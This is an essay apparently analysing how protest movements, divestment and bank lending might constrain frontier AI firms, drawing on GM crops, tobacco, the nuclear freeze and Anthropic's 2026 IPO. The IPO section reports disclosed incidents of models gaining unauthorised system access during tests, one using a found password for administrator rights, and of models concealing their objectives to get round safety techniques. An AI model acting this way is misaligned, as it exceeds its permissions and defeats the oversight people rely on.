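Governments acted soon afterwards. In June 1999 France, Italy, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals. An approval then needed 62 of the member states' 87 votes, and these five had 30. The European Union approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, has been grown there on a large scale, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 individual countries have been able to ban cultivation, and more than half have done so.

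The European movement against genetically modified food was lucky in its timing. In March 1996 the British government admitted, after years of reassurance, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The scandal left many Europeans unwilling to trust officials about food, although it had nothing to do with genetic modification. A similar campaign largely failed in the United States, where there was no such scandal and farmers had adopted genetically modified seeds quickly. More than 90% of American maize and soybeans are now genetically modified.

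Several of the largest companies did retreat in the late 1990s, cutting their spending on agriculture or selling their agricultural divisions, according to Schurman and Munro in *Fighting for the Future of Food*. *From Streets to Suites* describes an earlier fight inside German drug companies, where protest weakened the managers who favoured biotechnology and made investment look less certain. Some of the firms then moved money away from biotechnology projects in Germany. If the work went ahead elsewhere, protest had moved it rather than stopped it. This kind of leakage certainly happened in farming. The world's farmers planted under 2 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and about 190 million in 2019, and Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soya every year to feed its livestock.

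### Tobacco

A few companies made nearly all American cigarettes. Most were publicly traded, but the buyout firm KKR took one, RJR Nabisco, private in 1989 and listed it again two years later. The buyout made little visible difference to how the company sold cigarettes. Its Joe Camel cartoon ads, which critics accused of appealing to children, began before the buyout and ran until 1997. The industry's allies included tobacco farmers, advertisers and members of Congress from tobacco-growing states.

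About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The rate fell to 33% in 1980, 25% in 1990 and 11.5% in 2021. Much of the early decline came from people who read the news and quit, before many places had restricted smoking.

Activists changed the argument in the 1970s by speaking for people who didn't smoke. Clara Gouin, a Maryland mother, founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution in 1971, and chapters spread quickly. They demanded clean air in shared rooms, which was harder to dismiss as interference in a private choice. They had little hope in Congress, so they went to city councils and state legislatures. Minnesota required no-smoking areas in most public places in 1975, and by the 1990s hundreds of towns had their own rules. Smoking bans and higher taxes probably account for a good part of the later decline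 in smoking, though researchers can't neatly separate their effects from those of changing habits.

The national breakthrough depended on a leak. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. Weeks later, Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher in California, received a box of internal papers from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson, including one from 1963 in which a company lawyer called nicotine addictive. States began suing tobacco companies in 1994 to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. Individual smokers had nearly always lost their lawsuits because juries thought they had chosen to smoke, but that reasoning didn't apply to states. In November 1998, 27 years after Gouin's first meeting, the biggest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising.

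State attorneys general and private lawyers won that settlement, not the activists, although decades of campaigning had made the industry a popular target for lawsuits. The companies raised prices to cover the payments and stayed very profitable. They also had customers abroad, and the number of smokers worldwide rose from about 1.0 billion in 1990 to 1.1 billion in 2019.

### The nuclear weapons freeze

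Today's campaign to freeze AI takes its name from the campaign against nuclear weapons, so that campaign's results matter more here than those of other movements. The nuclear weapons industry was also the target least like an ordinary company. Private contractors built the missiles and ran the warhead plants, but the government paid for everything and decided how much to buy.

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Activists thought a decade of arms talks had merely written the arms race into treaties, and that a halt would have to come before reductions (Evangelista, 2026, *Dr Strangelove Lives On*). Peace groups were already asking for an American moratorium. In December 1979, Forsberg told them that most of the public would agree with them if the moratorium also applied to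 the Soviet Union (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*).

Randall Forsberg was right that the public would support a nuclear weapons freeze. Wittner reports that voters backed it in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts in November 1980, and in nine of the ten states that voted on it in 1982. Together with local ballots, the 1982 votes covered about a third of the American electorate. Nearly a million people rallied in New York that June. In 1983 polls, 72% were in favour and 20% against.

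The government never agreed to a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding, heavily amended resolution in May 1983, and the Senate defeated its own version. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984. Then in December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today.

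Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, thinks AI campaigners should copy the nuclear freeze campaign. He points to its demand that anyone could understand, the local votes that gave a small group early wins, and a coalition that included retired admirals, unions and Catholic bishops. His account of how to build a movement is hard to fault. The campaign went from a four-page manifesto to what was then the largest protest in American history in a little over two years.

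Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, regards AI campaigners' choice of the freeze movement as a model as a sign of their dogmatism. He adopts the verdict of the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Krauthammer's main complaint, as quoted in Partisan Review (1986), was that a freeze was meant to lead to real reductions but "removes any leverage we might have to bring them about". Wattenberg (1987) similarly argued in *America's Conservatives Mustn't Block the Fruits of Peace Through Strength* that if both sides had frozen their arsenals, the Soviets would have kept a thousand warheads on their SS-20 missiles, the Americans would have had no medium-range missiles to trade for them, and there would have been no treaty.

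The history of the INF Treaty largely supports that argument. Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, after enormous protests in Europe but before the American freeze campaign was a national force. His government then stationed hundreds of new missiles in Europe and bargained them away. Griffith's (2025) review of Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade* makes this point against the book, which credits activists with shifting the American and Soviet governments from limiting weapons to reducing them. A literal freeze in 1982 would probably have left more missiles in Europe than the treaty did.

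But a movement can be wrong about policy and still push a government towards a better one. Wittner's best evidence comes from inside the White House. Robert McFarlane, who later became Reagan's national security adviser, ran an interdepartmental group to fight the freeze, and said afterwards that the freeze campaign had threatened support for new weapons in Congress. Reagan himself seems to have responded to the pressure. In April 1982 he began saying that a nuclear war could not be won, and in the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons.

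Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, thinks Wittner gives the nuclear freeze movement too much credit. The arms build-up continued despite the campaign, which had lost its force before the 1984 election. Reagan had also wanted to abolish atomic weapons since 1945, so he may have needed little persuading. Peterson adds that the movement grew during a deep recession, when voters resented military spending for other reasons. Unemployment rose from 7.2% to 10.8% in two years.

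The other difficulty is that there would very likely have been no treaty in 1987 without Gorbachev. Wittner quotes him saying that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements, and Evangelista reports that Forsberg's ideas about purely defensive armies caught on in Moscow. But Gorbachev also had a weak economy and a ruinous military budget. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* notes that former Soviet leaders denied being intimidated by American strength. That is some evidence against the hawks' view that this strength forced a deal, though former leaders rarely admit that they made a deal out of fear.

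The clearest constraints came through Congress's control of money. Cortright (2022) thinks the movement succeeded, but concedes in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* that the House resolution did nothing to restrain the build-up. He points to a parallel campaign against the MX missile, which helped cut the number of missiles from 200 to 50 over five years. The missile's opponents included ranchers and the Mormon Church, who didn't want missiles moving around Utah and Nevada. Congress also cut off money for nuclear tests, but only after the Cold War was over.

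Lovely is mostly right about organising, and Rothman has a good case against the policy. The AI campaign has also dropped the mutual commitment that Forsberg thought would win the public over. Protesters who ask Congress for a national freeze are asking the United States to stop alone. Krauthammer's objection applies with more force to that demand, because the United States would have less to offer China in return for stopping. An international pause of the kind PauseAI wants is much closer to Forsberg's idea.

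### Who gets chosen as a precedent

Americans have built great movements against corporate power, but also many that almost nobody remembers. Writers who want to encourage a new movement naturally cite the successes. Common Dreams' *Wanted* (2026), a call for a populist campaign against the AI industry, reminds readers of the great movements of the past.

Studying only successful campaigns can make useless tactics look effective, an error called *selection bias*. Imagine 100 campaigns, of which 10 succeed. Nine of the 10 winners had a simple slogan, so someone who studies only the winners would recommend simple slogans. But suppose 81 of the 90 losers had one too. Then 9 of the 90 campaigns with a slogan won, as did 1 of the 10 without one. Both rates are 10%, so the slogan made no difference.

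Kolb complains that researchers have concentrated on strong or successful movements. Most comparisons of anti-nuclear campaigns also drew on the same four countries: France, Germany, Sweden and the United States. Many credited open political institutions for movements' success. Across all 18 countries Kolb studied, openness had no significant correlation with how campaigns turned out. The correlation became significant only when he left out Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where movements had prevented a first reactor from being built.

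The bias can also hide successes, because a country that rejects a technology early leaves little to write about. In Kolb's data, the most successful anti-nuclear movements were in Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, and scholars had mostly ignored them because the conflicts there were smaller. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf in 1978, but voters narrowly refused to let it start.

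### Which conditions does AI share?

| Case | Years from first mobilisation to a binding effect | Harm people could see nearby | Easy substitute | State's position | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | About 10, to California's 1976 law | Yes | Yes: coal and gas | Federal support, some states opposed | Some |
| Nuclear power, Germany | 27, to the 2002 law | Yes | Yes: mostly coal at first | Support, then split | Little |
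| Nuclear power, France | No national limit | Yes | Few: little domestic fuel | United support | High |
| GM crops, Europe | 3, to the 1999 block on approvals | Little | Yes: ordinary crops | Split | None |
| Tobacco, US | 4 to a state law, 27 to the national settlement | Yes | Not needed | Split | None |
| Nuclear freeze | About 5 to the MX limit, 7 to the INF Treaty | Only near bases and plants | None | Government opposed the freeze | Very high |
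| Frontier AI | – | Data centres and some products | Existing models | Support, with growing splits | High |

Most people could picture a reactor accident near their home or smell smoke in their office. AI has local harms too, particularly from data centres, but campaigners who fear superintelligence are worried about other harms. Like the nuclear freeze movement, they have to make people afraid of something that has not happened, though the freeze movement could point to Hiroshima and they have no comparable event.

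A ban on training stronger AI models would not require a substitute for existing ones, because customers could keep using them. Germany, by contrast, had to replace the electricity from every reactor it closed. This advantage depends on the ban covering every firm, since customers could otherwise switch to a rival's newer model.

AI has few producers, like the industries in all of the earlier cases. A regulator can watch five companies more easily than five thousand, but a small group can also coordinate its defence, as the tobacco companies did for forty years. European supermarkets were decisive in the campaign against GM food. AI has no obvious equivalent, because its buyers are millions of people and businesses, and several of the largest intermediaries own shares in the AI firms.

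State backing and military value are the least encouraging conditions for campaigners. Governments want AI for intelligence and weapons, and American officials often describe its development as a race with China. France's government stayed united behind nuclear power, and the movement against nuclear power achieved almost nothing there. However, the leaders of the AI industry disagree about how fast to go, and politicians in both American parties have criticised the industry. In Kolb's study, such division was the best predictor of a movement's success, so campaigners may gain more by widening it than by holding a bigger march.

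Comparisons with nuclear weapons also have limits. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that they are leading AI policy astray. A warhead needs rare material from large, specialised plants, while anyone can copy a finished model in minutes, so checking compliance could be harder for AI. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws warnings for AI from arms control, starting with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. The two sides were divided over the number of yearly inspections on Soviet soil: the Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. They settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect, and both countries went on testing underground for decades.

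Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026, wants binding federal rules by January 2030, less than three and a half years later. Only the European campaign against GM crops moved that fast. It had an advantage because companies needed permission to sell a new crop, so five governments could stop them by withholding votes. Opponents of the American supersonic airliner had a similar advantage because the project depended on annual funding from Congress. They organised in 1967, and Congress ended the project in 1971 by declining to fund another year of work. No frontier AI firm needs a licence or an annual grant from Congress to start training a model in the United States. Campaigners there would first have to create a power to refuse permission, and then persuade somebody to use it.

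## Can campaigners cut off the firms' capital or make it dearer?

Most frontier AI firms need other people's money to train their models, so some campaigners have turned to *divestment*, which means selling or refusing to hold a company's shares or debt to change its conduct. Selling shares probably does very little to companies this large. Refusing to lend has done more in the past, mainly when most of an industry's lenders took part.

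### From a sale to a smaller company

When a pension fund sells its Anthropic shares, Anthropic loses no money, because another investor pays the fund for them. Any financial effect has to come later, through the *cost of capital*, the yearly return that investors expect from a company. To find buyers, the sellers have to accept a lower price. If the company then issues new shares, it gets less for each one and must give up more of its future profit to raise the same amount. Some projects are no longer worth funding, so the company grows more slowly.

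Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will earn $1.1 billion a year indefinitely. If investors expect a return of 10% a year, the data centre is worth $1.1 billion ÷ 0.10, or $11 billion, so the company builds it. If they expect 12%, it is worth about $9.2 billion and the company doesn't. But if they expect 10.1%, it is worth $10.9 billion and the company still builds it. Divestment that raises the cost of capital therefore deters investment only if the increase is large.

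Divestment may also work through stigma. A university that sells its shares in a company tells the public that it finds the company's business shameful. That could put off recruits, customers and legislators even if the sale doesn't affect the share price.

### How much selling raises the cost of capital

In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimate that divestment from companies that fail ethical screens has raised those companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company that had to offer investors a 10% return would now have to offer 10.0044%.

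In a 2023 presentation of the same research, Berk and van Binsbergen give an approximate formula for the change:

increase ≈ *M* × *V* × *γ* / (1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

*M* is the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe government debt, historically about 6%. *V* is the avoided companies' fraction of the stock market's value, and *γ* is the fraction of investors, weighted by wealth, who refuse to hold them. *ρ* is the correlation between the avoided shares and all the others, which equals 1 if they always move together.

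Other investors have to hold the shares that the refusers won't, and *γ* / (1 − *γ*) measures how much more they hold. If 2% refuse, the others each hold about 2% more than before and want little extra return for it. If 80% refuse, the others hold five times as much as before and want to be paid for the risk. The last term matters because an investor will readily swap one share for another that behaves almost identically. With *V* at 27%, *γ* at 2% and *ρ* at 0.93, the formula gives the 0.44 basis points. Even if 33% of investors refused, the highest figure that Berk and van Binsbergen found for ethical investing, the increase would be only about 10.6 basis points. They conclude that more than 80% would have to refuse for the effect to be significant.

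AI shares behave less like the rest of the market, so the effect could be larger. Suppose AI companies make up 30% of the market, their correlation with other shares is 0.8, and a tenth of all investors refuse to hold them. Then

0.06 × 0.30 × (0.10 / 0.90) × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.0007, or about 7 basis points.

This version of the formula assumes that the avoided shares are about as volatile as the whole market. If AI shares are 1.5 times as volatile, the full formula multiplies the result by 1.5², giving about 16 basis points. A firm raising $100 billion would then have to offer its investors an extra $160 million a year. That is a real cost, but it is small next to the $70.7 billion of purchases and leases that Anthropic has due in a single year.

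Winning over a tenth of investors would also be very hard, because together they would hold roughly $7 trillion of American shares. Even all state and local pension funds would not be enough, since Common Dreams puts their total assets at $6.1 trillion, and only part of that is in shares.

Market evidence so far is consistent with the model. When the index compiler FTSE adds a company to its stock index of American companies that pass its social and environmental tests, the company's share price rises by about a quarter of a percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

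The formula applies to listed shares, which anyone can buy. A private company has fewer possible investors, so each refusal could matter more. But in May 2026, before its listing, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Democracy Now!'s *Anthropic Confidentially Files for IPO* (2026). A few investors refusing on ethical grounds would have made no visible difference to a round of that size.

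### Sell or vote?

Hart and Zingales, who proposed the theory of amoral drift, think concerned investors should usually keep their shares and vote. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), they and Broccardo imagine a company that can spend money to stop harming the public. Suppose the change would cost the company $100 million and spare the public $300 million of damage. A shareholder who owns a hundred-thousandth of the company loses $1,000, while society as a whole gains $200 million. She will vote for the change if a dollar for other people is worth a thousandth of a cent to her. If most shareholders care that much and the vote is binding, the company changes.

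Selling requires much more of an investor. She gives up a profitable investment, her sale barely moves the price, and people who care less buy what she sold. In the model, only investors who care a good deal divest, and nobody does unless the most concerned are willing to bear most of the cost of the clean-up themselves. Sellers are also tempted to cheat, because once a company has reformed they would earn more by buying shares in one that hasn't.

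But voting depends on a majority of shareholders caring about more than money. Without one, Broccardo and colleagues find selling more effective, though it still usually falls short of the best outcome. They also note that founders can block a shareholder revolt in advance by giving shares unequal votes, as the founders of Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet have done. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk advises investors to instead buy enough of a company to replace its managers, but they can't do that if its founders hold most of the votes.

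An investor who sells Meta shares gives up a vote that could not have changed the result, which weakens the most common argument against divestment, that the seller loses her influence. At companies like this, the better option is whichever gets more attention, and that is probably selling. Newspapers cover a shareholder vote twice at most, but they can cover a divestment campaign every time a famous institution joins it. Broccardo and colleagues admit that their model leaves out the effect of this attention because it treats people's values as fixed. The publicity also puts pressure on people who don't care about the issue, and it works just as well for a bad cause as for a good one.

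### South Africa

The best-known divestment campaign was against apartheid. In the 1970s and 1980s, students, churches and unions pressed American universities, cities and states to sell shares in companies that operated in South Africa. Many did, and scores of American companies left South Africa.

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied how markets responded when institutions or legislatures announced new pressure over South Africa, or when companies pulled out of the country. They found little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. They attribute this to South Africa being a very small part of these companies' business. That explanation doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose entire business is AI, so the study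 is weaker evidence against AI divestment than it first appears.

Lenders had a more visible effect. In July 1985, soon after South Africa declared a state of emergency, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans there. Other banks followed, the rand fell sharply, and the government froze repayments on about $14 billion of foreign debt. American campaigners had criticised Chase's lending for years, but the uprising in the townships had made the loans look risky to any banker. The following year, Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and banned most new American investment in the country. Campus campaigns had helped force members of Congress to take a position on apartheid. So divestment may well have added to the economic pressure on South Africa by making a law more likely, even though it had no measurable effect on share prices.

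### Coal and its banks

The campaign against fossil fuels began on American campuses around 2011 and spread from endowments to banks and insurers. More than 100 large financial institutions have announced limits on coal, according to *Coal Divestment*, a list kept by IEEFA, a research institute that supports the move away from fossil fuels.

Coal companies depend on loans from banks that know them well. A company that loses its bank has to persuade a new one that knows much less about its mines and debts. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) estimate that the banks that adopted coal policies had been providing 60% of the industry's debt finance.

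It is hard to show that banks caused the drop in lending, because coal companies might have wanted fewer loans. Green and Vallee compared banks lending to the same company in the same year, and found that those with strict policies lent it significantly less. They then measured each company's exposure to these policies, based on the banks it had relied on before any of them adopted one. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure (a typical difference between companies) went with a 20% fall in yearly borrowing. Most of the affected companies did not find the money elsewhere. Kevin Ball, finance chief of the Australian miner Whitehaven Coal, said in 2020 that its banking relationships were strong. By 2023 he complained that it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding".

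Exposed owners were also more likely to close their power stations. Green and Vallee first estimated that the policies had prevented a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions between 2015 and 2021, then lowered the figure to 0.62 billion tonnes in the journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*. That is still a large effect for voluntary promises, but world coal production kept growing.

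Bank policies don't always work. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied earlier promises to limit loans for mountaintop removal, a kind of mining that blasts away summits to reach coal. On average, neither lending nor mining changed much, and they suspect that banks made the promises mostly to look green. But large banks and banks under media pressure did cut their lending, which is encouraging for campaigners. Green and Vallee also cite a study of Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop certain legal but disreputable businesses. Those businesses replaced all the lost funding, because only a few banks had cut them off.

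The policies can also be temporary. The six largest American banks left a climate alliance of lenders in late 2024 and early 2025, while Republican politicians were attacking it, and the alliance closed in October 2025.

### Which of AI's funders can outsiders reach?

Like coal, AI needs outside money. Palladino (2026), in *Your Retirement Savings Are Fueling the AI Bubble*, cites a projection by the rating agency S&P that the largest data centre owners will spend $7 trillion by 2030, much of it borrowed. But AI's lenders face a much higher concession cost, in Luders's terms, because they would be giving up one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world, whereas coal's lenders were leaving an industry with poor prospects in many rich countries.

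Public pension funds are probably the easiest of AI's funders for campaigners to reach. Elected officials or workers' representatives often sit on their boards, and in New York State an elected comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, is the sole trustee. Palladino argues that pension funds now finance AI without their members knowing, by investing in private equity and private credit funds. She cites a report by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform that attributes 25–30% of data centre financing to private equity firms. Private funds don't have to tell savers what risks the funds are taking, which makes it hard for pension fund members to know which investments to object to.

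Pension boards must act in their members' financial interest, so they need a financial reason to refuse an investment. They are also slow to change policy. A pension fund that has joined a venture fund as a limited partner normally can't withdraw early. It can refuse to join the venture firm's next fund, or negotiate an agreement that excuses it from certain investments. If it opts out of only the AI deals, the other limited partners cover its share and the AI company receives the same amount. A threat to stay out of the next fund puts more pressure on the venture firm, but a successful firm can usually find other partners.

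Endowments and foundations have to worry about their reputations, but some have decided that buying shares in AI firms is more ethical than avoiding them. *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) reports that the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together paid $7.5 million for Anthropic shares in 2024 because they thought its mission fitted theirs. By this autumn the shares were reportedly worth about 50 times as much, or $375 million. Some investors think it is better to favour the most responsible company in a harmful industry than to avoid the whole industry, because favouring one company gives its rivals a reason to improve. This makes sense for someone who wants safer chatbots, but someone who wants a pause in AI development would be funding one of the companies driving it.

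Campaigners can target banks through their branches, customers and well-known chief executives, and six of the biggest in America are among the main backers of data centres. Crosman (2026), in *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash*, reported in August that local opposition wasn't slowing the banks down but was making them rethink how they manage risk. Large technology companies can also raise money without bank loans. For Meta's Hyperion data centre, a joint venture raised $27 billion by selling bonds, and the asset manager Pimco bought $18 billion of them, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Expose* (2025). Persuading every commercial bank to refuse to lend would not have stopped that deal. Campaigners would have had to persuade Pimco not to buy the bonds, though they might at least have had a single target.

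Insurers can stop a project without having put any money into it, because lenders rarely finance a building that nobody will insure. After campaigns, several have refused to cover new coal mines and power stations. Insurers' caution about AI has so far come from their own fear of losses rather than from campaigns. In November 2025, some American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

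Campaigners have little influence over the sovereign funds, cloud companies and founders. Singapore's GIC and the Gulf states' funds answer to governments that want a place in the AI industry. Norway's fund is the most open of the large sovereign funds, since it publishes its holdings and has excluded companies on ethical grounds. But in November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended those exclusions after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell the largest technology companies. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic as well as investing in it, so campaigners who asked them to divest would also be asking them to give up a customer. The founders have most of their wealth in the companies they run, so they can't easily divest.

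Venture firms fall somewhere in between, because they rarely deal with the public but do depend on limited partners. In December 2023, Amnesty and the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre surveyed the ten largest venture funds investing in generative AI and two start-up accelerators. Amnesty International USA's *Venture Capital Firms Funding Generative Artificial Intelligence Ignoring Duty* (2023) reports that three of the twelve mentioned a public commitment to responsible technology, and only one said it checked for human rights problems before investing. The twelve included Lightspeed and General Catalyst, which were among Anthropic's investors in 2025. The survey is three years old, and published policies are a poor guide to what investors discuss in private, but it suggests that limited partners had not been asking for much. Limited partners could require such checks at little cost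 to anyone, so campaigners could realistically demand them, though an AI firm that passed every check could still train a much more powerful model.

### The campaigns of 2026

The petition against Anthropic's listing, Action Network's *STOP Funding All AI IPOs & NO AI Bailouts*, addresses the people finance campaigners think they can sway: the heads of JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, public finance officials, and large asset managers. It asks them to boycott the IPO, pause all investment in AI and data centres, and pledge that public and retirement money won't rescue AI companies. Its sponsors include Stop Funding Billionaires, the Action Center on Race and the Economy, Americans for Financial Reform and the American Association of University Professors.

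The boycott failed, since Anthropic completed the largest IPO on record. A pause in all AI investment is even less likely, because each bank that agreed would lose its fees to a competitor.

A government pledge to refuse bailouts could raise the cost of capital more than either. Lenders who expect the government to rescue a borrower will lend to it more cheaply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company has a 5% chance of defaulting within a year, and that its lenders would then recover 40% of their money. To break even, they need to charge about 3.2 percentage points above the safe rate of interest. If they think there is a 50% chance that the government would rescue the company, they need only about 1.5 points. A pledge that removed this hope would therefore raise the company's borrowing cost by about 1.6 percentage points, ten times the effect of a tenth of investors refusing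 its shares. This would work even if nobody sold for ethical reasons. But investors have to believe the pledge, and governments find it hard to keep such promises in a crisis, when jobs and pensions are at stake.

Stephen Lerner, a labour organiser who helped lead Justice for Janitors, makes the broadest case for a financial strategy. That campaign won contracts for office cleaners by pressing building owners and their investors as well as the small firms that employed the cleaners. AI Now Institute (2025) lists Lerner with the Action Center on Race and the Economy, one of the petition's sponsors. In *Trump and technofascism took a hit*, published six days after the midterm elections, Lerner (2026) argues that technology billionaires desperately need data centres to expand, that the vote showed the public was against them, and that campaigns should now combine to cut off their money.

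Lerner's timing is good, because lenders who already doubt that a loan is safe need less persuading to refuse it. But janitors asked for wages that landlords could afford, while a campaign to stop the expansion altogether asks investors to accept a loss on what they have already put in. Lerner also worries that AI speculation could crash the whole economy, and a sudden loss of financing could trigger such a crash.

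### The November sell-off

On 3 November, American voters rejected data centres in nearly all of the local ballots about them and elected governors in Texas, Georgia and New Mexico who had promised some kind of slowdown in building. The wider stock market rallied for a day (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*), and Palladino puts the day's loss at $3.2 trillion.

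Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would stall AI construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data centre capacity due to open in 2028. Shares in the chip designers Nvidia and AMD were down 9% and 15% respectively during the day's trading.

The divestment formula helps show how large those falls are. A share's price is roughly next year's payout divided by the gap between the return investors expect and the growth rate of payouts. If a tenth of all investors refused AI shares, the expected return would rise by 0.16 percentage points. If the gap was 4 points to begin with, that rise would lower the price by just under 4%. Nvidia's share price fell by more than twice that in a day, and no divestment campaign had persuaded anything close to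 a tenth of investors.

Reuters also attributes the fall to higher interest rates since late summer and doubts about whether AI spending will pay off. The seven largest technology companies had already lost nearly a trillion dollars in market value on 29 October, five days before election day, after earnings reports showed how much Google, Amazon and Meta were spending and borrowing. The election gave nervous investors another reason to sell, but nobody can say precisely how much of the fall it caused.

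A lower share price also doesn't prove that capital has become more expensive. If a law delays a data centre by two years, investors expect less profit and pay less for the shares, even if they want the same return as before. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, provide better evidence of a higher cost of capital. The price of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose to a record. Lenders who see that price will probably demand more interest on the next loan. A campaigner who wants fewer data centres will hardly care whether a project is cancelled because capital is expensive or because its expected profits have fallen.

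The sell-off hurt companies that depend on borrowed money much more than those with large profits from other businesses, which include Anthropic's biggest backers. CoreWeave's shares were down 12% that day, and those of three smaller data centre operators were down more than 14%, while Alphabet fell 2% and Amazon 2.5%. Anthropic listed successfully two weeks later, so the sell-off had not made it hard for the most sought-after AI firm to raise money.

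Expected political limits probably raise the cost of capital more than divestment does, but mainly for companies that supply computing power. That can still slow a frontier firm that rents from them, and it can also help the richest firms by letting them buy failed suppliers' assets cheaply. After the telecoms crash of 2001, companies bought fibre-optic networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build, and used them for years. If a weak data centre company fails, Google and Amazon would be well placed to buy its chips and keep using them.

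## Does a stock market listing make an AI firm easier to press?

When an AI firm lists, outsiders learn much more about it and gain some new ways to sue it. But they gain almost no power over its decisions if the founders keep most of the votes. The listing also adds many new owners who lose money if the firm slows down.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus describing the main risks to its business. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to these risks, while SpaceX's devotes 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

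Anthropic's warning of existential risk repeated what its executives had said for years, but the company also disclosed specific incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports its disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

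The company also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline" as a result. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both passages.

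Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most failures of control as ordinary engineering problems. He also concludes that the core of its business plan is recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters wanted to ban recursive self-improvement.

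### Why companies confess

Companies publish these warnings largely because they could be sued without them. People who buy shares in an IPO can sue if the prospectus contains a false statement about something important, or leaves out something needed to make it accurate. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For example, someone who bought 1,000 Anthropic shares at $83 each could claim up to $33,000 if the price fell to $50 because of a problem the company had left out of the prospectus.

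Listed companies can also be sued over what they publish later. In 2018 Google found a fault in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' data, and left it out of its next reports to investors. Rhode Island's public pension fund sued. In 2021 an appeals court let the case go ahead, because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as only possible when it has already happened. Google's parent, Alphabet, settled for $350 million in 2024. Cases like this probably help explain why Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins.

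However, securities law penalizes firms for hiding dangers from investors, not for creating them. An AI firm that accurately discloses a model's dangers has complied with this law, and the warning makes it harder for investors to sue later. Any damages go to shareholders, not to the people the model harmed.

### The call to block the sale

Campaigners also got to see Anthropic's accounts. On 2 November Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, used them to argue that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, should stop the offering. Scherer wrote that Anthropic had commitments to five suppliers of at least $582 billion that it could not cancel, that its growth had "slowed to a crawl" over the summer, and that nobody had formally audited its 2026 results. Like the campaign Stop Funding Billionaires, Scherer warned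 that ordinary savers would bear the loss.

Mowshowitz put Anthropic's third-quarter growth at 45%, which could be right even if its monthly revenue has not grown since July. For example, a company could have revenue of $3 billion in April, $4 billion in May and $5 billion in June, then $5.8 billion in each of the next three months. Its third-quarter revenue would be $17.4 billion, 45% more than the $12 billion of the second quarter. Anthropic will have to publish audited results for 2026 in the new year, several months after the public bought its shares.

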